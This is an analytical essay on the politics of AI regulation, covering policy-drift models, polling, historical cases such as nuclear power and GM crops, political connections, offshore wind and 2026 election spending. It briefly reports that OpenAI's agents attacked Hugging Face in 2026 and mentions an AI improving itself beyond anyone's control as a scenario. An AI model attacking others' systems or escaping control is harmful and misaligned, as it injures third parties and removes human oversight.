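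A more serious objection is that high kurtosis doesn't prove inattention. Wars and recessions arrive suddenly, so even an attentive government would sometimes make huge changes to its budget. A new AI model can likewise be much more capable than the last, which could also justify a sudden change in policy. And even if the theory is right, it describes the sizes of policy changes over many years and doesn't predict when the next one will come.

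### When the technology moves and the rule does not

Rules on new technologies are especially likely to become outdated. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, officials could change its course cheaply, but they don't yet know which harms will matter. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

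One of Collingridge's examples was lead in petrol. American companies began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and built refineries and engines to suit it. The government began to reduce the lead in the 1970s and banned it from fuel for road vehicles only in 1996. He advised people to favour decisions that they could correct later at low cost.

The dilemma applies unevenly to AI. A developer can retrain or restrict a model in weeks, so officials may still be able to change how AI companies run their services after problems appear. Data centres are harder to change. A county that decides on stricter limits after construction starts has to argue with a company that has already spent the money, and perhaps with a school board that has budgeted for the tax revenue.

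A rule's effects can change even if nobody updates it. *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker, 2020) defines policy drift as a change in a policy's outcomes because its rules have not kept up with circumstances. In an essay on political stalemate, Hacker and Pierson give the example of inflation eroding the federal minimum wage. Congress last raised it in 2009, to $7.25 an hour, so workers on that wage have taken a real-terms pay cut without any vote to cut it.

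Electricity pricing is an example closer to AI. Regulators have traditionally spread much of the cost of new power lines and power stations across all customers because everyone uses the grid. When a few data centres account for most of the new demand, the same formula makes households pay for equipment that the data centres need.

Callander and Krehbiel (2014), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, built a mathematical model of drift. The outcome of a policy (x) depends on both the policy itself (p) and the state of the world (ω):

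x = p + ω

A bill can pass only if two legislators, one on each side of the median, agree to it. Suppose the first wants an outcome of 0, the second wants 2, and the current law produces 1.5. Any change to the outcome would move it away from what one of them wants, and that legislator would block it, so no bill passes. Then a change in the world moves the outcome up or down by 0.5 with equal probability, so the same law now produces either 2 or 1.

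Callander and Krehbiel measure each legislator's loss as the square of the distance between the outcome and what that legislator wants. If the policy stays fixed, the first legislator expects to lose 4.75 over the periods before and after the change, and the second expects to lose 0.75. If they let an agency adjust the policy to keep the outcome at 1.5, their losses fall to 4.5 and 0.5. Both gain 0.25, the square of the shift in the world, so they can agree to delegate even though they cannot agree on any new law. They would accept an agency aiming for anything between about 1.39 and 1.54. Doubling the shift would quadruple the gain, so the case for giving agencies discretion should be strongest when a technology changes fast.

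In the model, the agency's aims stay the same. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, an agency's aims may change with each new president, and delegation could then add to the swings in policy.

Callander and Krehbiel mainly consider drift that leaves the outcome between what the two legislators want. But a standard result they use as a benchmark shows what would happen beyond that range in a single round of lawmaking. Suppose the median legislator wants an outcome of 1 and one of the two legislators wants 2. If the outcome drifts to 2.2, the legislator who wants 2 will accept anything down to 1.8, which is equally far from 2, so Congress moves it to 1.8. If the outcome drifts to 3, the same legislator will accept 1, so Congress moves it to 1, a correction five times as large.

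The legislators in this model are always watching, so they would normally act soon after the outcome passed 2, but real legislators, as Baumgartner and Jones describe them, may not notice until it reaches 3. When the outcome drifts and legislators are not paying attention, policy stays the same for a long time and then jumps.

Drift can also make a deal easier. *Dynamic Policymaking with Decay*, by Callander and Martin, models policies that work less well as the world changes, and argues that this overturns the classic idea of gridlock. When a rule serves everyone badly, opponents share a reason to replace it. AI developers may be in this position with state laws. Most of them want Congress to replace those laws, even if they have to accept some federal duties in return.

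### Electricity customers, workers and parents

Specialists can keep control of a policy as long as few other people feel its effects. AI has brought people into technology policy who had no previous interest in it, because AI affects their bills, jobs and children.

PJM, which runs the electricity grid for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C., holds auctions to pay power stations for being available when needed. The cost rose from $2.2 billion for the year starting in June 2024 to $14.7 billion for the next. PJM's independent market monitor attributed about $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion to data centres, including some not yet built. Utilities pass these costs on to customers, so even households that don't use AI can pay for its growth.

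*Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), a Semafor article, describes Democrats winning the November 2025 elections wherever they campaigned for limits on AI. Several wanted data-centre companies to pay more for their energy. In Georgia, Democrats won two seats on the commission that sets electricity prices after a campaign about rising bills. Weigel also explains why the AI industry could not easily copy the cryptocurrency industry's political spending, which Republicans credited with beating Democrats in 2024. Few Americans own cryptocurrency, so most voters had little reason to care how it was regulated.

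Fear about jobs is widespread but mostly concerns the future. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 84% of registered voters called AI a threat to American workers in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October 2026, compared with 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration. Far fewer people worry about their own jobs. Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Gallup, 2026) reports that 27% of workers fear technology could make their job obsolete. If layoffs made more people worry about their own jobs, politicians would come under much greater pressure.

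Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argued before the midterms that this could happen with only a small rise in unemployment. In an interview with Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, he said that AI is good at the work companies give to junior office staff. A government can offer early retirement to a 55-year-old steelworker, but not to a 22-year-old graduate. He expected voters to sympathise more with graduates than with steelworkers, because many voters have children who hope for office careers. He also thought that companies would blame AI for layoffs that had other causes, and that politicians would have strong reasons to repeat the claim. Schneider added that parents were already anxious because ChatGPT can do their children's homework.

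### What changed in public opinion

The polls that asked the same question in 2025 and 2026 show some worries growing and others staying level.

| Question | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk (voters) | About 62% | 62% |
| The US government should not use AI to choose military targets (voters) | 49% | 57% |
| Technology could make my job obsolete (workers) | 20% | 27% |

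The first two rows come from Reuters/Ipsos and the last from Gallup. Taiwan's United Daily News reports that the 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll sampled 4,506 adults, including 3,526 registered voters, with a margin of error of two points. The rise in opposition to AI targeting is therefore probably real.

Most of the other figures show opinion at a single point in time. In an October poll, 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In September, more than half of those surveyed said that slowing AI development would be good, and nearly three in four said that technology companies were not doing enough to prevent harm (International Business Times, 2026, *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI*). In May, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, with 48% of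 all respondents strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

Fear of AI can also appear to rise because a survey has started asking about it. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears put two AI worries in its top ten in 2026, with harm to politics third and harm to the economy seventh. But researchers had not asked these questions before, as Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* explains, so the survey cannot show a trend. Fear of political harm was less common among people who used AI every week (46%) than among those who never used it (55%). If using AI makes people less afraid, opposition could soften as AI use spreads, but it is equally possible that people who fear AI avoid it.

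Demand for regulation was already high in 2025. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*, cite a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. Trump signed his order against state AI laws seven months later. Politicians could therefore ignore what voters wanted for most of that year, because few voters were pressing them on it. By the autumn of 2026 candidates were campaigning on the subject. Attention had changed more than opinion, as Baumgartner and Jones would have expected.

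Even then, few voters saw AI as their top concern. On election day, about four in ten named the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). It probably helped that candidates could connect AI to the economy through electricity bills and jobs.

Democrats and Republicans also disagree less about AI than about most issues. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation. The gap was wider on limits to data-centre construction, which 69% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans supported. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation.

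In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure about it. Republican politicians can therefore change position on AI without upsetting many of their own voters, which makes a sudden shift easier. They could lose this freedom if party leaders take clear, opposing positions and voters follow them. AI policy would then depend more on who wins elections.

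One early forecast shows how hard it is to predict what will set off a jump. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (May 2025) predicted that the public would turn against light regulation, and that the reaction would cross party lines. Both predictions held up well. But the article predicted anger about privacy, biased algorithms, false information and Elon Musk's use of AI in government, and did not mention electricity bills or living near data centres. A company that relied on the forecast could therefore have prepared for the wrong restrictions.

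### Accidents and attention

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event, such as an accident, that moves an issue up the political agenda. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, who studied such events in the 1990s, added that they are rare, that they harm a particular place or group or show that worse harm is possible, and that the public and officials learn of them at almost the same time. Because the public finds out so soon, specialists lose the chance to deal with the problem quietly.

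The AI security incidents of 2026 meet only part of this description. They were sudden and alarming, and they revealed a danger of worse harm. But most people could not see the damage, and there was no community of victims to interview. Officials responded with the voluntary steps on testing and audits. The share of voters who feared losing control of AI was no higher in October 2026 than in August 2025, although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in between. So the incidents seem to have changed officials' minds more than the public's. An attack that cut off electricity or closed hospitals would be a much stronger test.

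Public attention to even the most shocking event fades, but the policies it prompts can last much longer. A month after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, 46% of Americans told Gallup that terrorism was their top concern. In August 2026 less than 1% did, according to GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans’ top concern* (2026). Congress created the Transportation Security Administration two months after the attacks, and it was still screening passengers a quarter of a century later. A company that expects to wait out the anger after an AI disaster may find that the resulting laws remain in force after the anger has faded.

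### Nuclear power in the United States

Baumgartner and Jones used American nuclear power as one of their main examples. From the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry, and a friendly joint committee of Congress oversaw the commission. Press coverage was mostly favourable until the late 1960s.

The arrangement broke up in the 1970s. In 1971 a federal appeals court made the commission take environmental reviews seriously. In 1974 Congress split the commission, creating a separate regulator, and in 1977 it abolished the joint committee. California banned new reactors in 1976 until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste.

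Utilities were also giving up on reactors for business reasons. Demand for electricity grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, while interest rates and construction costs rose. Utilities had cancelled more than 40 planned reactors by the end of 1978. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and they ordered no more for about three decades after that period.

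On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The regulator stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and demanded expensive changes to existing plants, and utilities cancelled dozens more projects. The accident made things worse for the industry, but the cancellations had begun years earlier, so someone who watched only for accidents would have missed the start of the decline.

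Nuclear reactors were cancelled for both regulatory and economic reasons, which are hard to separate. New safety requirements raised the cost of reactors, but slower growth in demand for electricity would have made many of them unnecessary anyway. The cancellations therefore make the change in policy look larger than it was.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union at first approved genetically modified (GM) crops, including several types of maize in 1997 and 1998. But many Europeans were unwilling to trust official assurances about food because of BSE, or "mad cow disease", which had nothing to do with genetic modification. In March 1996, after years of officials saying that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE. The first large shipments of American GM soya reached Europe later that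 year.

The EU approved no new GM crops for more than five years after October 1998, although no law prohibited approvals. In June 1999, five governments (Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg) announced that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients. A minority could do this because a new crop needed broad support from member states. A seed company reading the legislation in 1999 would still have found an approval procedure, even though approvals had stopped.

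The EU adopted the new rules in 2003 and approved a type of GM sweetcorn for food in May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina had already complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delays had broken trade rules. The ruling did little to help the seed companies. In 2015 the EU let each country ban the cultivation of GM crops, and more than half did. In the two decades after the moratorium, European farmers grew hardly any GM crops except one type of insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

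### The internet in the United States

American internet policy has been far more stable. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 included Section 230, which generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. In 1997 President Bill Clinton's administration said in a policy framework that the private sector should lead and that government should avoid undue restrictions on electronic commerce. The presidency changed parties in 2001, 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025, and the basic approach survived each time.

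There were exceptions. Congress passed laws on copyright and children's privacy in 1998, and in 2018 it removed some of Section 230's protection for sites that help sex traffickers. Net neutrality policy changed with control of the Federal Communications Commission, which adopted strong rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. A court struck them down in January 2025. Members of both parties have proposed abolishing Section 230, but Democrats tend to complain that platforms remove too little and Republicans that they remove too much, which makes it hard to agree on a replacement.

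### Why the internet's rules lasted longer

| | US nuclear power | GM crops in the EU | US internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission needed | A licence for each reactor | EU approval for each crop | None for most services |
| People with a visible benefit | Utilities, and customers if costs stayed low | Farmers and seed companies | Hundreds of millions of users |
| People who feared a cost | Neighbours and electricity customers | Shoppers | Few at first, later parents and publishers |
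| Shock | Slower demand from 1973, and an accident in 1979 | BSE, from 1996 | No single comparable event |

The most important difference may be the need for permission. Opponents of a reactor or a GM crop only had to delay a decision, but opponents of a website had to get Congress to pass a law. The obstacles in Congress therefore protected internet companies, while similar obstacles in Europe blocked seed companies. Courts also protected internet companies. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down most of a ban on sending indecent material to minors online because the ban restricted adults' free speech.

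Policy also depended on who benefited. European shoppers gained nothing obvious from soya that was easier for American farmers to grow, so they lost little by refusing it. Internet users would have noticed at once if a law had closed the services they used every day. Many of the internet's costs, such as harm to teenagers and the decline of local newspapers, took years to become clear.

AI has features of all three cases. As with the early internet, developers can release a model without a federal licence, and millions of people use chatbots. But a data centre needs land, permits and a grid connection, and it is visible to neighbours, many of whom get little from it. The restrictions that voters approved in November 2026 were on data centres. A law requiring government approval for the most powerful models, such as the one Hashim expects in 2027, would put developers in the same position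 as the seed companies, which could lose years because officials did nothing.

Three cases cannot show which of these differences matters most. The internet differed from the other two technologies in permission, benefits, costs and legal protection, and any one of these could explain most of the result. The cases were also famous, like Order 14110, so they don't show how often policy jumps. It is also uncertain whether the internet belongs in the stable group, because nuclear power would have looked stable too in 1968, after fourteen years of friendly policy under presidents of both parties.

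## What it costs to depend on one administration

A long run of friendly policy can persuade an industry that it no longer needs protection against the government, as nuclear utilities might have concluded in 1968. Relying on one administration can then harm a company or a campaign in three ways. The favours stop when the administration leaves office or changes its mind. The next administration may punish people who were close to the last one. And while the favours continue, the company or campaign may neglect other allies and the contracts and laws that would protect it without them.

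### What Suharto's favour was worth

Some of the best-known evidence comes from Indonesia, where companies run by President Suharto's children and friends prospered during his three decades in power. In *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), the economist Raymond Fisman used a consulting firm's ratings of how much the country's 25 largest business groups depended on political connections, from one (least) to five (most). The ratings covered 79 companies on the Jakarta stock exchange. He looked at six occasions between 1995 and 1997 when investors heard rumours that Suharto was ill.

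For every rumour, the more dependent companies had lower share price returns, by between 0.24 and 0.95 percentage points for each extra point on the scale. The gap was wider for rumours that came with larger falls in the whole market, which suggests that investors took those rumours more seriously.

A rumour only made Suharto's departure more likely, so Fisman had to estimate what his sudden death would have done. Combining the six episodes, he got this formula:

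Extra return per point of dependence = −0.19 + 0.28 × M

M is the Jakarta market's percentage return, excluding the part explained by movements in other Asian markets. In August 1997 Fisman asked investment bankers in Jakarta how far the market would have fallen if Suharto had died suddenly, and their most common answer was 20%. With M at −20, the formula gives an extra loss of about 5.8 percentage points for each point on the scale. The most dependent companies, four points above the least dependent, would have lost about 23 percentage points more.

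This figure is the gap between the two ends of the scale, though people sometimes quote it as the share of an average Indonesian company's value that came from Suharto. Fisman also warned that he was extrapolating well beyond his data. The basic pattern is more reliable. He checked whether dependent companies reacted more to bad news of any kind, and found no sign of this in the days after Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997.

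Share prices did not follow the same pattern when Suharto actually fell in May 1998. His children's companies lost a lot of value that year, but Fisman found no systematic link between a company's dependence on Suharto and its share returns. Riots, a collapsing currency and an international rescue package were also affecting prices, and the new president was an old ally of Suharto's. The damage is clearer over a longer period. *Does Democratization Promote Competition?*, a World Bank working paper, found that manufacturers with ties to Suharto lost substantial market share after he resigned.

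These companies were also less likely to raise capital abroad, Leuz and Oberholzer-Gee found in *Political Relationships, Global Financing and Corporate Transparency* (2003). State-owned banks lent to them cheaply at home, and foreign investors would have examined their affairs more closely. In the version published in 2006, Leuz and Oberholzer-Gee found that after Suharto's fall, companies that had been close to him struggled to form ties with the new government, performed worse than others, and later turned to foreign investors. Some may have been badly run, which would also explain their reluctance to face foreign scrutiny and their poor results.

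### Turkish builders in Libya

Libya offers better evidence on retaliation, because a revolution replaced Muammar Gaddafi's government in 2011 after 42 years in power. Darendeli (2015), in *An Investigation of Firm Responses to Rapid vs. Continuous Institutional Change*, compared eight Turkish construction companies that were working there when the uprising began (he published a version of the study with T. L. Hill in 2016). All eight had needed some relationship with the Gaddafi family to win work, but they differed in what they built and whom else they knew.

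Darendeli interviewed executives, Turkish officials and staff at the contractors' association, then gave each company a point for each of five outcomes it had seen by June 2012: local people had protected its sites, its cash flow had suffered little, it had escaped the new government's sanctions, it had collected most of what it was owed, and it had been promised future work. A partial success counted as half a point.

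| Company | Main projects | Cultivated local families | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUR | Hospital, university, railway | Yes | 4.0 |
| REN | University, airport | Yes | 4.0 |
| YUK | University, roads | Yes | 3.5 |
| SEM | Hotel, university | No | 2.0 |
| TEK | Water pipeline | No | 2.0 |
| YAS | Palace, university | No | 1.5 |
| DEY | Villas | No | 1.0 |
| REL | Shopping mall | Yes | 0.5 |

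The new government did retaliate against people and companies it associated with the Gaddafis. Its Law 36 froze the assets of more than 200 people and 78 companies, and barred the companies from further work. The law named three of the eight builders, including REN. But officials REN had known for years kept their jobs and lobbied for the company, which got part of its money and went back to work on the airport. During the fighting, the owners of a hotel REN had built drove 300 kilometres to escort REN's workers to the Egyptian border, and men from local families guarded YUK's construction sites.

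TEK had kept the most distance from the Gaddafis, working through an international consortium with contracts that international bodies guaranteed. This protected its contract, and it expected to be paid, but it had gained no allies and nobody protected its sites. TEK decided not to seek more work in Libya.

The top three companies all knew local families and worked on things the public could use, so the comparison cannot show which helped more. REL also had local ties, but it was building a mall in a joint venture with the Gaddafis and came last, which suggests that local ties were not enough. In a follow-up study, *Surviving the Arab Spring* (2021), Darendeli, Hill and colleagues concluded that socially useful products did more to help companies survive than long experience of a country and ties to its elite did.

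Eight companies is a very small sample, and the scoring is crude. SEM and TEK both got two points, even though SEM's Libyan business was essentially destroyed and TEK chose to leave. Libya also returned to civil war in 2014, so a 2012 promise of future work may not have been worth much.

### How much of this applies to democracies

Researchers have found much smaller effects in the United States than in Indonesia. Goldman, Rocholl and So's *Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?* (2008) sorted large companies by whether their board members had ties to Republicans or Democrats. In the week after the 2000 presidential election, the Republican group gained nearly 3% in value and the Democratic group lost nearly 3%, according to the trade publication PLANSPONSOR. Do, Lee and Nguyen's *Political Connections and Firm Value* studied very close elections for governor, where luck largely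 determines the winner. Companies whose directors had social ties to the winner rose in value by 3.89%.

Political connections sometimes have no measurable value. *Estimating the Value of Connections to Vice-President Cheney* (Fisman et al., 2012) used a similar method and found that ties to Cheney were worth roughly nothing to shareholders, even though he was one of the most powerful vice presidents in American history.

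One reason for the difference is that Suharto could decide who got a licence or a loan, while an American president shares power with Congress, the courts and the states. Companies can also have ties to more than one politician. Vanderbilt University's *Firms can lose big when politicians die unexpectedly* (2009) reports that larger companies lose less when a politician they are connected to dies, possibly because they have ties to other politicians.

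But democracies replace their leaders more often. Suppose a company in autocratic Indonesia loses 23% of its value once in 31 years, when the ruler falls. That averages about 0.7% a year. An American company with a 50% chance of losing 3% every four years loses about 0.4% a year on average. The Indonesian company's loss is nearly eight times as large when it happens, but less than twice as large per year.

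The studies of autocracies are therefore a reasonable guide to how an American company could lose from one election, but a poor guide to how much. They become more relevant if officials make more decisions case by case. Do and colleagues found that ties to a governor were worth more in more corrupt states. Nvidia's sales to China depended on a president's decision about its own product, and a company in that position resembles a Jakarta conglomerate more than most American companies do.

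### Offshore wind

The average effect on share prices also hides what can happen to a single project. Offshore wind developers depend heavily on the federal government, which leases them the seabed and approves their construction plans. In 2021 the Biden administration set a target of 30 gigawatts of offshore wind by 2030, and it later approved eleven large projects.

The developers had some reason to expect this support to last. Trump's first administration had auctioned seabed leases off Massachusetts in December 2018 for a record $405 million. But Trump had disliked wind turbines for years, and in May 2024 he told a rally in New Jersey that he would end offshore wind on his first day back in office. On 20 January 2025 he stopped new leasing and told agencies to stop issuing permits for wind projects while they reviewed the policy.

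Then the administration began stopping projects that already had all their permits. On 16 April 2025 the Interior Department ordered the Norwegian company Equinor to halt Empire Wind 1, off New York, which was about 30% complete. The department let work resume on 19 May, after talks involving Governor Kathy Hochul. On 22 August it stopped Revolution Wind, off Rhode Island, which was about 80% complete, with 45 of its 65 turbines in place. The developers, the Danish company Ørsted and its partner, sued, and Judge Royce Lamberth let them restart work on 22 September.

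The Interior Department stopped both projects again three months later. On 22 December it suspended all five large wind farms then under construction, citing national security risks that it said were classified. The developers sued, and judges in three federal courts let every project resume. The completion figures are approximate and come from the developers.

| Project | Developer | Complete in December 2025 | Judge allowed work to resume |
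|---|---|---|---|
| Revolution Wind | Ørsted and a partner | 87% | 12 January 2026 |
| Empire Wind 1 | Equinor | 60% | 15 January 2026 |
| Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind | Dominion Energy | Two-thirds | 16 January 2026 |
| Vineyard Wind 1 | Avangrid and a partner | 95% | 27 January 2026 |
| Sunrise Wind | Ørsted | 45% | 2 February 2026 |

These were preliminary rulings, so the judges had not finally decided whether the suspensions were lawful. In a separate case in December 2025, Judge Patti Saris struck down Trump's freeze on wind permits because agencies had not given adequate reasons for it. But her ruling did not reopen leasing, and Congress had restricted tax credits for wind in July 2025. A wind farm that starts construction after 4 July 2026 gets no federal tax credit unless it is running by the end of 2027, which is too soon for almost any new offshore project. By February 2026, developers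 could therefore finish the wind farms they had started, but had little reason to begin another.

Winning in court did not compensate the developers for the delays. Revolution Wind's owners said the first stoppage was costing them more than $2 million a day, or over $60 million for the month. Dominion put its losses from the December order at more than $5 million a day. Equinor warned that it would probably have to abandon Empire Wind if it could not restart by 16 January, because it might lose the specialised ships it had booked. On 15 January it won permission to restart.

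The orders also hurt projects they did not cover. On 11 August 2025 Ørsted said it could not sell a share of Sunrise Wind on acceptable terms, partly because the Empire Wind order had frightened investors. It asked shareholders for about $9 billion, and its share price fell by nearly a third that day. Equinor had already written down its American offshore wind business by $955 million, blaming tariffs and the loss of future projects that would have shared its port.

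Projects not yet under construction did worst. Atlantic Shores, off New Jersey, had its main federal approvals but had not started building at sea. Shell, one of its two owners, wrote off nearly $1 billion in January 2025, and in June the developer asked New Jersey to cancel its contract to support the project. The five wind farms under construction had an advantage in court because their owners could show a judge that a delay would cause large, immediate losses.

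Trump did not cause all of the industry's losses. In October 2023, Ørsted cancelled two projects off New Jersey that the Biden administration supported, because interest rates and supply problems had made them too expensive. It wrote down its American business by about $4 billion that quarter. The administration had helped developers get permits but could not make the projects profitable.

The wind developers lost money mainly because policy changed, and there is little sign that Trump was punishing them for their ties to Biden. Besides Biden's support, they had the backing of governors in New York, Connecticut and Rhode Island, who fought for the projects, and they held leases and permits that they could defend in court. A company that relies only on an official's goodwill would have no comparable legal claim.

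### What technology donors bought in 2026

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections. Press reports give different totals, and the most reliable figures come from campaign finance filings. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) used filings up to the end of June to examine the two largest AI groups. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spent more than $24 million. Public First Action, which favours stricter rules, had spent $20 million. It had also received $20 million from Anthropic, and a spokesman said it could use that money only for public education. The two groups said they had raised more than $200 million between them.

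The larger totals published after the election cover technology donors' spending on any cause. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, report that Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, and that the founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, in *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, put Musk's spending at nearly half a billion dollars, a figure that must include other states. Miller and Morris of the Financial Times count more than $600 million from technology donors to Republican groups. Musk had many interests besides AI, so none of these totals measures what the industry spent on AI policy.

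Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler say that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mostly to Republican campaigns. Miller and Morris say that the couple gave $25 million to Leading the Future, and that after some of OpenAI's staff objected, Brockman told the staff he would not give another $25 million he had pledged. The two accounts probably differ because the couple had also given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a group that supports Trump.

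Candidates backed by Leading the Future did well at first, winning 25 of the 26 primaries they had faced by the end of June. The group could have achieved this without changing any votes, by backing likely winners. Its most visible success was the defeat of Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had championed New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. CNBC reports that the group spent about $8 million against him. His defeat punished an opponent but left the law in place, and the group itself had come to support the law after the governor got legislators to weaken it.

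The November results were much worse for technology donors. Musk's candidates for governor and senator in Texas both lost. A group closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to save Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Miller and Morris report that the new Texas governor's promised moratorium could threaten Musk's plans for a supercomputer near Brownsville.

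It is hard to say what the money had bought before then. The administration gave the AI industry much of what it wanted, including an attempt to override state laws, but Trump had promised to cancel Biden's AI order before most of these donations. The industry's main request to Congress, a federal law preempting state rules, failed even while Republicans controlled both chambers. The cryptocurrency industry, whose main political group spent $200 million in 2024 on candidates from both parties, did get a major law from the next Congress.

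Some Democrats now want to use their new powers against the donors. Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. Representative Greg Casar, who leads the progressive caucus, wants Democrats to hold AI billionaires accountable instead of taking their money. The party would probably have investigated AI companies anyway after the security incidents of 2026, but the donations gave it another reason.

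The companies began preparing for this before the vote. According to Miller and Morris, Palantir and Meta hired lobbying firms with closer ties to Democrats, and OpenAI hired Jessica Schumer, whose father leads the Senate Democrats. At Meta, Brian Rice, a Democrat, has taken a larger role after Joel Kaplan, a Republican, left. An executive at another large company said he would support both parties in future elections because he expects voters to turn against the Democrats within two years.

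These approaches may have come too late. The AI companies backed one party so openly that they now have critics in both. Shaunna Thomas, an opponent of the companies who runs a political group that supports regulation, told the Financial Times that Congress would distrust any proposal simply because it came from them. Some on the right distrust them too. The Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser wants his party to send the technology executives back to Silicon Valley, and the Trump supporter Laura Loomer predicted that the executives would return to funding the left.

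### Advocates who court one party

Anton Leicht, the Carnegie fellow, had warned AI policy organisations about the same danger in May 2025. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem* he describes how, after Trump's re-election, groups that had tailored their message to the Biden administration rushed to sound Republican. Many of them expected very powerful AI to arrive before January 2029, and thought this administration was the only one they would have a chance to influence. They began to promise "American leadership" or victory over China in their proposals.

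Leicht thinks most such attempts fail, because officials can tell when a group has changed its language to please them. Many of these organisations were young and had few people with experience of party politics, so they made the change clumsily. Officials who had regarded a group as a source of neutral expertise would then see it as a political opponent in disguise, and the group would have been better off changing nothing.

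Courting Republicans also makes Democrats trust advocates less. A party believes converts are loyal only if they have given something up, usually the other party's trust. Leicht points out that Democrats were working out their own technology policy in 2025 and would tend to oppose whatever sounded like Trump's. He thought the most likely result was that advocates would fail to change Republican policy but sound so right-wing in the attempt that Democrats rejected them too.

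He describes two less obvious drawbacks. An organisation that judges every idea by its chances in the current Congress will discard ideas that could pass in the next one. It may also help a government do things it opposes by repeating that government's slogans. For example, many AI policy groups had adopted the language of an "AI race" with China. The administration used the same language to justify scrapping the AI Diffusion Rule, although most people in the field wanted tighter controls on chip exports.

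Leicht objects to groups that change their language without changing their policies. He does not object to working with Republicans where the agreement is real, as it often is on national security or the effects of AI on workers.

Events since then partly support him. He thought Republicans could well lose the midterms, and they did. He also argued that neutral experts would be well placed to use an outside "wake-up call", and the administration turned to testing after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed security officials. But there is little evidence that Democrats have shunned advocacy groups for courting Trump. In November they were angry at donors who had paid for Republican campaigns, which is a much bigger commitment than putting "America First" in a policy proposal.

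*Failing the Future*, which Leicht wrote in the spring of 2026, makes the related argument that the AI industry had kept Congress from acting by opposing nearly every proposed rule, but had left moderate politicians with nothing to defend when voters asked what they had done about AI. Other people would then write the rules that eventually came. Leicht expected the industry's position to collapse around 2028, but after the midterms that date looks about two years too late.

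Leicht was less convincing on tactics. He argued that the attacks on Bores had raised Bores's profile and brought him donations. He allowed that Bores might still lose, as Bores later did, but said that a defeat with several possible causes would not frighten other politicians. That is plausible, though an industry group could reasonably count the result as a win.

### The case for courting whoever is in power

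Access to an administration is often worth having while it lasts. Brown and Huang, in *All the President's Friends*, used White House visitor records from 2009 to 2015 and found that company share prices tended to rise when executives met senior officials. The companies later got more government contracts and more relief from regulation. When Trump won in 2016, those with access to the Obama administration lost value relative to similar companies. A company could expect this loss and still want the meetings, because it keeps the profits from contracts it has already completed. Nvidia, for example, had stopped shipping its Hopper chips to China by November 2026, but it kept what it had earned from earlier sales.

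Keeping a distance can also achieve nothing. No builder could have worked in Libya without dealing with Gaddafi's government, so a company that refused would have avoided the sanctions only by having no business there. An AI policy group that waited for a friendlier Congress would have had no influence on two years of executive orders. Leicht himself accepts that having a reputation for independent expertise is worse than being on the inside, though he thinks it is much better than being an outsider nobody trusts.

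The most serious objection to Leicht's argument is that the decisions that matter most about AI may all be made within one presidential term, and if so, there is little reason to protect a reputation for the next one. He replies that even if highly advanced AI arrives by 2028, governments will still have to decide how people use it and what happens to jobs and the balance of power between countries. Later policy would stop mattering only in a few scenarios, such as an AI system that rapidly improves itself beyond anyone's control. He thinks these are too unlikely to plan around, but concedes that readers who disagree could dismiss most of his argument.

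A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Let w be the share of important decisions that will fall within the current term, g the influence a group gains now by courting the administration, and l the influence it loses afterwards. Courting pays if

w × g > (1 − w) × l

which means that w has to be greater than l / (g + l). If the later loss is twice the present gain, more than two-thirds of the important decisions have to fall within the term. If the loss and the gain are equal, half is enough. But if courting gains a group nothing, it does not pay however soon advanced AI arrives. Leicht thinks that for many groups g is close to zero or even negative, so the strength of the timing objection depends on whether officials actually listen to new converts.

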